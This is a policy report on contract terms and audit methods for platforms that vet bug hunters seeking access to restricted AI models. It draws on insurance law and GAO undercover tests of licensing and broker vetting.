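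A platform often learns of trouble from others, such as a customer who complains about a hunter or a hunter who reports a stolen password. The contract should require the platform to pass any such warning to the developer within 24 hours, even if it has not finished investigating. The contract should also require the developer to ask the platform whether a hunter has permission when it sees the hunter's requests aimed at an unfamiliar server.

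A bond can make the platform less willing to report misuse that the developer has not noticed. Suppose that, without a bond, reporting would cost the platform $200,000 in payments and lost business. If there is a 50% chance that someone traces the misuse anyway, silence has an expected cost of $100,000, so the platform saves an expected $100,000 by not reporting. With the $200,000 bond also at stake, reporting costs $400,000 and silence an expected $200,000, which doubles the expected saving from silence to $200,000.

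The contract can reduce this problem by letting the platform keep the bond if it reports promptly. Reporting would then cost the platform $200,000, the same as the expected cost of staying silent if the chance of tracing was 50%. At any higher chance, the platform would be better off reporting. But the developer would also have to prove that the platform had known. A platform could prevent this by not investigating complaints, which is another reason to list examining every complaint as a required check.

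Some misuse will leave no trace in the platform's files, so the developer should not treat a lack of reports as evidence of good vetting. It should never pay a bonus for a year without incidents, because the platform could earn the bonus by not reporting incidents.

### Indemnity and liability cap

The OpenAI addendum is much harsher on approved organisations than platforms' own terms are on platforms. The organisation is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. It must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties because of use that breaks the addendum. The usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this.

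An earlier general contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, was milder. It let customers build OpenAI's models into products for their own users and held customers responsible for those users. It capped liability for most claims at twelve months of payments, with no cap on claims under an indemnity or for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Under the addendum, an organisation may share its access with outsiders if OpenAI consents in writing. If OpenAI gave a platform that consent and changed nothing else, the platform would take on unlimited liability for every hunter it admitted, whereas its own customers could usually recover no more than about a year's fees from it.

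An unlimited indemnity may achieve less than it appears to. The OpenAI clause applies only when OpenAI has to pay someone, and most victims of a cyberattack would have trouble winning a claim against it. The money also goes to OpenAI, so a victim without a claim gets nothing. When the clause applies, it gives OpenAI less reason to be careful.

A clause that made platforms liable for everything a hunter does would punish careful platforms as well as careless ones. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its own checks to prevent all misuse, and a platform's checks will not be perfect either. The rating agencies' response to the Dodd-Frank Act suggests that a platform under such a clause might refuse more people instead of investigating them better.

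A better clause would tie the platform's liability to its own conduct, so that it could protect itself by doing its work properly. The platform would pay for losses that result from a skipped check, an inaccurate report or a late warning, up to a cap well above its annual fee. The cap would not apply if the platform had lied or hidden an incident. If the platform had done every check properly and the hunter had still committed a crime, the developer would bear the loss.

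### Making sure the platform can pay

A liability clause is worth only as much as the platform can pay. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. They can lose at most $30,000, so they act as if the harm were only $30,000. As a result, they take too little care and are too willing to start risky activities.

A platform could make this problem worse by setting up a separate vetting company with few assets. The developer should therefore ask the parent company to guarantee the contract. The developer should also read the accounts, as insurers must under the NAIC model law, which requires two years of audited statements showing that a managing general agent has a positive net worth.

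The model law also requires a bond of at least $100,000 or 10% of the premiums the agent brought in during the previous year, with a maximum of $500,000. A surety company usually provides such a bond. If the agent fails to pay, the surety company pays and then tries to recover the money from the agent, so the agent still has a reason to be careful.

The $200,000 bond in the example falls within the insurers' range, but the conditions for losing it matter as much as the amount. Shavell finds that people with limited assets take more care when care frees them from liability completely than when it only makes an accident less likely. The same applies to a platform that loses its bond only if a traced misuse follows a skipped check.

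Suppose a hunter has a 0.3% chance of misuse without the $500 check and a 0.2% chance with it. If the platform would lose its bond after any traced misuse, the check saves it $200 on average. If it would lose the bond after traced misuse only when it had skipped the check, the saving rises to $400, because doing the check removes the risk to the bond. The $500 check would then be worthwhile with a bond of about $270,000, compared with $800,000 under the first rule.

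This kind of bond does not affect a platform that does every check and then approves a hunter who is plainly too risky, so that platform's cutoff would return to 0.4%. Individual logins can fix this by making misuse traceable. If someone traced every misuse, the cutoff would be 0.2%, and a bond of just over $100,000 would make the platform do the check. Thorough tracing with a modest bond for skipped checks is therefore better than a large bond for any misuse. The developer should still pay for the check, or the platform may avoid the cost by turning the hunter away.

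### Holding back fees

A small platform may not be able to post a bond, but the developer can hold back part of its fees instead. If the developer owed $600 for each of 1,000 reviews and kept a third for a year, it would hold $200,000. The platform would get $400 upfront for a check that costs it $500, leaving it $100 short on each review until the developer released the rest. A very small platform might therefore need the developer to hold back less.

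Bugcrowd should find the idea familiar, because it can withhold money from a service provider's payments when someone makes a claim that the provider has to cover. It can hold back the cost of defending the claim, plus a reasonable amount as security.

Insurers also delay payments to managing general agents. Some receive a share of the profits, called a profit commission, which gives them a reason to avoid bad customers. But an agent that estimates future claims itself could guess low and collect a share of profits that later disappear. Under the NAIC model law, such an agent must wait one year for its share on property insurance and five years on casualty insurance, where injury claims can take a long time to emerge. The insurer must also verify the profits before it pays.

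A platform has the same opportunity if it controls the incident reports. One year would probably be enough to find missing checks, but a crime might not be discovered for several years. A five-year delay would be hard on a small company, so the developer could release most of the money after a year and keep the bond until a year or two after the last approval expires.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can pay for more harm than the platform could afford, but whether it makes the platform more careful depends on how well the insurer can observe the platform's care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell considers someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves that person $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that depends on their level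 of care, the same reduction saves them $500.

The same calculation applies to a platform. The check saved it $100 when its exposure was $100,000. If the platform had a $500,000 policy priced according to its vetting, the check would save it about $500, enough to cover the cost of the check.

If the insurer cannot see how careful the platform is, the platform pays the same premium however carefully it vets. Insurance then makes it less careful, because it has less to lose from an attack, and Shavell finds that simply requiring enough assets may work better. Insurers have little experience of vetting for restricted models, so they would probably price their first policies without knowing much about the platform's work. The developer could help by sending the insurer the results of its rechecks.

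The developer also has to read the exclusions. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and many exclude liability a company took on only by signing a contract, which could include the indemnity itself. Cyber policies may exclude attacks backed by a government. A policy may also exclude problems the platform knew about before buying it. Shavell notes that American courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that public policy forbids. A platform with a certificate showing $10 million of cover could therefore have none for the harm the developer was worried about.

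A developer can also demand too much security. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best minimum level of assets is always below the full harm, because a higher minimum shuts out people whose activity is worth the risk. A developer that demanded a $5 million bond might be left with only one or two large platforms to choose from, and would then find it harder to drop one.

### Suspension and termination

Ordinary commercial contracts give a company time to correct its mistakes. Under Synack's customer agreement, either side has 20 days to fix a serious breach before the other can end the contract. That is reasonable for a late invoice, but a criminal with access to a restricted model could do a lot of damage in 20 days.

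Under the NAIC model law, the insurer may end the contract for cause with written notice, and it may suspend the agent's authority while the two dispute the cause. OpenAI's addendum gives OpenAI wider powers. It can take any action it thinks necessary to protect its services or business, including ending an organisation's access without a refund.

A contract for vetting should let the developer immediately suspend an individual hunter, or the platform's right to recommend new ones, and give its reasons later. But such broad powers can make a platform afraid to report bad news, so the developer should promise not to end the contract over a single incident that the platform reported promptly, unless the platform was seriously at fault.

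The contract also has to cover hunters who already have access. If the developer ended the arrangement because the platform had ignored complaints, it would have to review those hunters quickly, starting with anyone who had a complaint on file, and would need the platform's vetting files to do so. Under the model law, an insurer and an agent that settles claims jointly own the claim files. Similar joint rights over vetting files would prevent the platform from withholding them, although privacy law may require the hunters' consent or another legal basis for sharing.

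The threat of termination is stronger if the developer has an alternative. A small team that accepts applications directly would let honest hunters keep working after the developer dropped a platform.

### Separating vetting from sales

The contract gives the platform reasons to be careful, but the platform's employees may have other incentives. A sales manager whose bonus depends on a large customer's renewal will not want to lose that customer's favourite hunter.

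Vetting staff should therefore report to someone without a sales target, and their bonuses should not depend on approvals or bounties. Sales staff should not be able to change a file or contact the reviewer about a pending case. If they do make contact, the reviewer should record it where the developer can see it.

Insurance law treats the way a manager is paid as a sign of a conflict of interest. The NAIC model law exempts some managers within an insurer's corporate group, but only if their pay does not depend on the volume of premiums. It also forbids an agent to employ someone who works for the insurer, and insurers generally may not put an agent's officers on their boards. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if the platform also hosts its bug bounty program, because the person who manages its relationship with the platform might prefer to overlook poor vetting. The developer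 should assign the two contracts to different managers, so that a dispute over one does not affect the other.

Separating sales from vetting is hard in a company of twenty people, where the founder may run both. The developer could let such a platform supply files but not recommendations.

The contract should also control marketing, because a promise of access to restricted models could attract the wrong hunters. Managing general agents need an insurer's written approval before they use advertising about its business. Under the same rule, a platform could not advertise quick approvals or describe a hunter as trusted by the AI developer without the developer's written approval.

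### Appeals for refused hunters

Heavy liability encourages platforms to refuse hunters, especially newcomers. With both the full bond and complete tracing, the platform in the example would refuse a hunter with a 0.15% chance of misuse, even though that hunter is worth approving.

An appeal lets a refused hunter correct mistakes, such as the platform confusing two people with the same name or counting a complaint that the customer later withdrew. The hunter should receive a reason specific enough to answer, and someone outside the platform's vetting team should decide the appeal. The developer is the natural choice if it did not make the original decision. The developer should also pay the platform for the extra work, so that the platform does not lose money by reopening a case.

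Some hunters may already have legal rights when a platform refuses them. When American banks asked whether they had to notify applicants whose accounts they refused to open, the US Treasury replied that they had to comply with laws on adverse decisions. One of these, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers some decisions based on reports bought from outside companies, so it may apply to a platform that refuses someone because of a purchased background check.

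A full explanation could reveal which customer complained or help a criminal learn what to hide. The platform can usually describe the conduct and the date without naming the customer, and it can withhold details when the police are investigating.

Appeals will not help newcomers whose refusals involved no mistake. The developer could offer them a weaker model for six months, or pay for a longer review with more references. It should have someone recheck refusals as well as approvals.

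### A model term sheet

These terms suit a platform that recommends hunters while the developer decides who gets access. The amounts are all illustrative, and all except the liability cap come from the invented example. A real contract would need the platform's own figures and a lawyer's advice on local law.

| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| Decision | The platform sends the full file and a recommendation. The developer reads the file and decides. |
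| Limits | Up to 1,000 hunters, for named models and countries. The platform may not delegate vetting. |
| Checks | Identity, control of the account, all conduct complaints, two customer references, current permission to test and a background check where lawful. |
| Payment | The developer pays $600 for each completed review, whatever the result, and nothing extra for an approval. |
| Missing checks | An independent reviewer repeats 10% of reviews, including refusals. The platform repays $6,000 for each one with a missing check, up to its total fees for the year. |
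| Logs | Each hunter has a separate login. The developer stores the logs. |
| Incident notice | Each side warns the other within 24 hours of suspected misuse, a stolen account or a serious complaint. |
| Bond | $200,000, refilled after each loss. The platform loses it if misuse follows a skipped check or if it hides an incident. |
| Liability | The platform pays for losses caused by its own failures, up to $1 million, with no cap for lies or hidden incidents. |
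| Ability to pay | The platform supplies audited accounts, a parent company guarantee and the full insurance policy, including exclusions. |
| Suspension | The developer may suspend a hunter or new recommendations at once and must give reasons within five days. |
| Termination | Either side may end the contract for a serious breach. The developer keeps copies of the files and reviews existing hunters. |
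| Staff | Vetting staff have no sales targets. They record any contact from sales staff about a pending case. |
| Appeals | A refused hunter receives a reason and may appeal within 30 days to someone who did not make the decision. |
| Developer's duties | The developer remains responsible for its approvals, pays for the checks and monitors use. Relying on the platform does not excuse a failure to do so. |

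## Testing whether the platform vets as promised

Even if a contract lists every check a platform must run, the AI developer still has to find out whether the platform runs them. The developer has four main ways to do this.

| Test | Detects | Misses | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious applicants who should fail | Skipped or careless checks | Honest users who later turn to crime; stolen accounts | Consent from the platform and the company that checks identities |
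| Repeat checks of a random sample of approvals | Missing evidence and ignored complaints | Complaints the platform never recorded; good forgeries | A legal basis for sharing hunters' files |
| Comparison of several brokers | Unusual approval rates; one person behind several accounts | Faults that all the brokers share | Little for totals, but a legal basis for matching individuals |
| Review of refusals | Honest hunters whom the platform turned away | Hunters who never applied | As for repeat checks, with more care over data on ethnic origin |

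### Undercover applications for radioactive materials

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has repeatedly used fictitious companies to test who can buy radioactive material. Many industrial machines contain small amounts of it, but a terrorist could combine it with explosives to make a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states, while other states license buyers themselves.

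*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how GAO investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. They invented a president and a radiation safety officer, then applied for a licence from the NRC for one company and from a state regulator for the other. The NRC's examiner asked them to promise that the machines covered by the licence would return to the company's office between building sites. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise, and the NRC granted the licence about four weeks after they had applied. The NRC's guidance suggested 12 checks, including an internet search for the company, but examiners could skip them if nothing seemed suspicious. The state's examiner said she would visit the premises, so the investigators withdrew that application.

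The investigators then altered the NRC licence to remove its limit on quantity. Two suppliers offered to sell them machines that together held enough material to be dangerous under international guidelines.

The NRC suspended its licensing program when it learned of the test, and within two weeks it issued new criteria for deciding when to visit or meet an applicant. The NRC later required fingerprints and criminal background checks for people with access to larger quantities of radioactive materials, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The panel found that GAO knew every step the NRC would take because the NRC had published them.

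The next test gave regulators a better chance to notice the fraud. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three fictitious companies that applied for licences in 2015, each with rented premises that the investigators left empty on purpose. One regulator refused a licence after failing to confirm the safety officer's invented work history, among other problems. Another wanted to see a secure, working site before granting one. The third accepted promises to build the facilities and hire staff later, and its official handed over a licence at the end of the visit. Using that licence and an altered copy, the investigators got two suppliers to agree to sell them radioactive material that, taken together, reached the next level of danger.

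The regulator that granted the licence had been rated satisfactory in every area of its latest NRC review and used a longer application form than the other two. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under closer supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. Three applications are too few to rank regulators, but a developer should not treat a good audit or a long questionnaire as proof that a platform vets carefully.

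According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state revoked the licence and found that its reviewer had not followed all the procedures. The NRC gave examiners more training and reminded them not to presume that applicants were honest. It had already told regulators to visit all unknown applicants. According to GAO, the NRC's updated 2019 guidance clarified which applicants counted as unknown and included questions about whether they could keep the material secure.

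The NRC did not fix the problem of altered licences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because someone spotted the forgery. The NRC's commissioners then split 2–2 on a rule that would have required suppliers to confirm such licences with the regulator, and as of March 2026 they had taken no further action. An AI developer should likewise test what happens after an approval, for instance whether a hunter approved for a weak model can get into a stronger one.

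### Designing fictitious hunters

GAO could use new companies in its tests because the regulators kept no long history of their applicants. A platform vets hunters using its own records, so a fictitious hunter needs a history on the platform. To create one, a cooperating customer could accept several reports from the test account and then file a complaint about it. Each fictitious hunter should have one clear fault, such as an unresolved complaint, an expired permission to test or a reference from someone who will deny having given it, so that the developer knows which check failed if the platform approves the hunter.

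GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes a test involving real brokers. In late 2024, GAO applied for subsidised health insurance for four fictitious people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The federal marketplace required identity documents from the two who applied directly, and accepted fakes. Nobody asked for identity documents from the two who applied through brokers, whom insurers pay. When the system flagged the false numbers, the brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through. All four received cover, and the marketplace initially approved 19 of GAO's 20 fictitious applicants for 2025.

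The two cases show how an intermediary can help an applicant past a failed check, so a developer's tests should include hunters who fail a check and then ask the platform's staff for help. Two cases are too few to show that brokers are usually careless, and GAO warns that its results do not generalise to all enrolments.

GAO investigates on behalf of Congress, but an AI developer has no such authority, so the contract has to permit fictitious applications and the company that checks identities has to agree to them. Even with their permission, testers should not forge passports or use a real stranger's identity, because either can be a crime. Volunteers with genuine documents can test most of the other checks. If officials take part in the vetting, the developer also needs the government's consent, because lying to a federal agency can be a crime. Anthropic vets members of its most permissive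 tier together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

Testing a platform with a fictitious bug hunter should not give anyone access to a restricted model, even if the hunter passes vetting. In a similar test in 2022, GAO refused delivery of the radioactive material it had bought. A developer can likewise give the fictitious hunter an account that never connects to the model.

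### What 60 refusals prove

Suppose a platform would approve a share *p* of the fictitious applicants it receives. The chance that it refuses *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest pass rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a platform refuses all 60 fictitious applicants, its true pass rate for such applicants is probably below about 5% (3/60). This estimate uses the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had more than 30 patients and had not yet seen a particular complication.

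| Fictitious applicants, all refused | Highest plausible pass rate | Chance that this many applicants would expose a platform with a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% |
| 150 | 2% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

A platform that approves one in a hundred applicants it should reject would get through a test of 60 such applicants without a mistake more than half the time. If it approved one of the 60, the upper limit on its error rate would rise to about 8%.

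The calculation assumes each applicant is a separate test. Sixty hunters with the same fake reference would show little about whether the platform reads complaints. The result also covers only the kinds of fault the testers thought of, and a real criminal may have a better disguise.

### How many approved users are bad

The developer mainly wants to know how many dangerous people have access, which depends on how many apply as well as on what share of them pass vetting. Suppose 10,000 hunters apply and 1% of them, or 100, intend to misuse the model. If 5% of those 100 and 90% of the 9,900 honest applicants pass, the platform approves five dangerous hunters and 8,910 honest ones. The five make up about 0.06% of the 8,915 approved.

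Nobody knows the true figure for the 1%, and fictitious applicants cannot reveal it, because the developer decides how many of them to send. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of applicants who are bad | Share of approved users who are bad | Bad users per 10,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 29 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 61 |

In the worked example of the platform's incentives, approving a hunter stopped being worthwhile once the chance of misuse reached 0.2%. The average approved hunter's chance of misuse would exceed that level if more than about 3.5% of applicants were malicious. That share could easily rise when a stronger model comes out, because criminals would have more reason to apply.

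The 5% pass rate is also the highest plausible value after 60 refusals, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such upper limits can mislead in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. A developer should at least repeat the calculation with a lower rate. At 1%, one bad applicant would get through, and the share would fall to about 0.01%.

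### Misuse that begins after approval

Testing with fictitious applicants doesn't measure the risk from hunters who were honest when they applied. If 0.1% of the 8,910 honest hunters turned to crime or had their accounts stolen each year, that would add about nine cases a year, more than the five bad applicants who got through the vetting. The 0.1% is invented, but whatever the true rate is, refusing every fictitious applicant would not lower it.

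Access can also spread through people around an approved user. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor.

Health insurance is again a useful comparison. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that the federal marketplace checks every week that its roughly 96,000 agents and brokers still have licences. But a genuine licence does not show how an agent will behave. Complaints tied to confirmed cases of agents enrolling people or switching their plans without permission more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

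Activity records were more useful for finding shared accounts. Some agents appeared to search for 600 to 1,000 people in a day, which suggested that several people were using one login. In March 2024 the marketplace began requiring agents to sign in every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and it tightened account matching. Officials say the number of sessions then fell sharply. A developer can look for similar patterns in its own logs, such as a hunter's account that is active around the clock.

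### Repeat checks of approvals

For a repeat check, the developer picks approvals at random and has an outside reviewer redo the vetting, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The reviewer should see the evidence but not the platform's conclusion, and should phone the referees instead of reading notes of earlier calls. This tests the platform on real hunters, and the developer could add extra files from the platform's highest earners, whom it least wants to refuse.

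If the reviewer rechecks 100 of 1,000 approvals and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 28 of the 1,000 are faulty. The reviewer may also miss complaints that the platform deleted or never wrote down. Asking a few customers whether they have complained about a hunter would catch some of these.

Hunters should be told when they apply that an outside reviewer may read their files. In Europe, the developer and the platform also need a legal basis for sharing the data, and stricter rules apply to criminal records. The reviewer rarely needs the technical details of flaws in customers' systems, so the platform can remove those details from the files.

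### Comparing brokers

A developer that uses several brokers can compare the share of applicants each approves. If two approve 70% and a third approves 95%, the third may be lenient, or it may attract better hunters. The best evidence comes from hunters who applied to more than one broker, because the brokers were assessing largely the same record. The developer should look first at those whom one broker refused and another approved.

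Incident rates are much harder to compare. If hunters at one broker have a 0.2% yearly chance of misuse and hunters at another have a 0.4% chance, a developer would need to track about 12,000 hunters at each broker for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. A broker that reports every suspicion will also look worse than one that hides them, so the developer should keep a separate count of the incidents it finds itself.

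Matching records can expose problems sooner. In the health insurance data, GAO found one Social Security number on more than 125 policies in one year. Typing errors explain some duplicates, but tests with fictitious applicants would not have revealed any of them. A developer could search for payment accounts or devices shared by supposedly different hunters. The brokers should send such data only to the developer, because competition law may restrict what competitors share with each other.

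### Reviewing refusals

In the example, the platform refuses 95 bad applicants and 990 honest ones, so about 91% of the people it turns away are honest. Some refusals of honest applicants may be reasonable, because the platform cannot know their intentions, but others will come from mistakes or prejudice.

The outside reviewer should also recheck a random sample of refusals. The developer can compare refusal rates by country and experience, then check whether any differences have legitimate explanations, such as sanctions. For a more direct test, it can submit pairs of applications from fictitious hunters with the same record but different names or countries. A consistent difference in outcomes within the pairs would be strong evidence of unfair treatment. European privacy law sharply restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, so this test may be easier to justify than asking real hunters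 about their ethnicity.

### When to act

The developer should set its thresholds before it sees any results. These are illustrative ones for a platform with about 1,000 approved hunters:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One or two of 60 fictitious applicants pass | Find the cause, recheck the same reviewer's recent approvals and send 60 more applicants |
| Three or more of 60 pass | Suspend new recommendations until the platform passes another round |
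| More than five of 100 rechecked approvals lack a required check | Suspend new recommendations and recheck every current approval |
| More than ten of 100 rechecked refusals have no good reason | Have someone else review all the year's refusals |
| The platform fails a second round, falsifies a file or hides an incident | Remove the platform and review its hunters |

A platform with a 1% pass rate would let through three or more of the 60 only about 2% of the time, while one with a 10% pass rate would do so about 95% of the time. A platform with a 5% pass rate would avoid suspension about 40% of the time, so the developer needs to repeat the test at least yearly. The developer should suspend recommendations after a single failure if it is serious enough, such as when staff read a credible complaint of hacking and approved the hunter anyway.

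### How a platform could game the tests

A platform could get a perfect score on fictitious applicants by refusing every newcomer. The developer can prevent this by including volunteers with good records and counting wrongful refusals as failures.

Staff might also learn to recognise the tests. If fictitious hunters all join in January, report flaws to the same customer and never collect their rewards, a platform could vet them thoroughly and approve everyone else without reading their applications. Testers should spread applications over the year, vary the customers and retire any account that staff may have identified. Few people at the platform should know when a round of tests begins, and none of them should work in vetting or sales.

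A platform that faces repeat checks could still cheat by completing a file after the reviewer has chosen it. The developer should therefore receive a copy of each file on the day of the decision and draw the sample from those copies.

The developer may not want to find failures either, especially if it relies on the platform for much of its growth. An outsider judging the arrangement should ask who chose the tester, how many fictitious applicants the tester sent in the past year and how many passed vetting.
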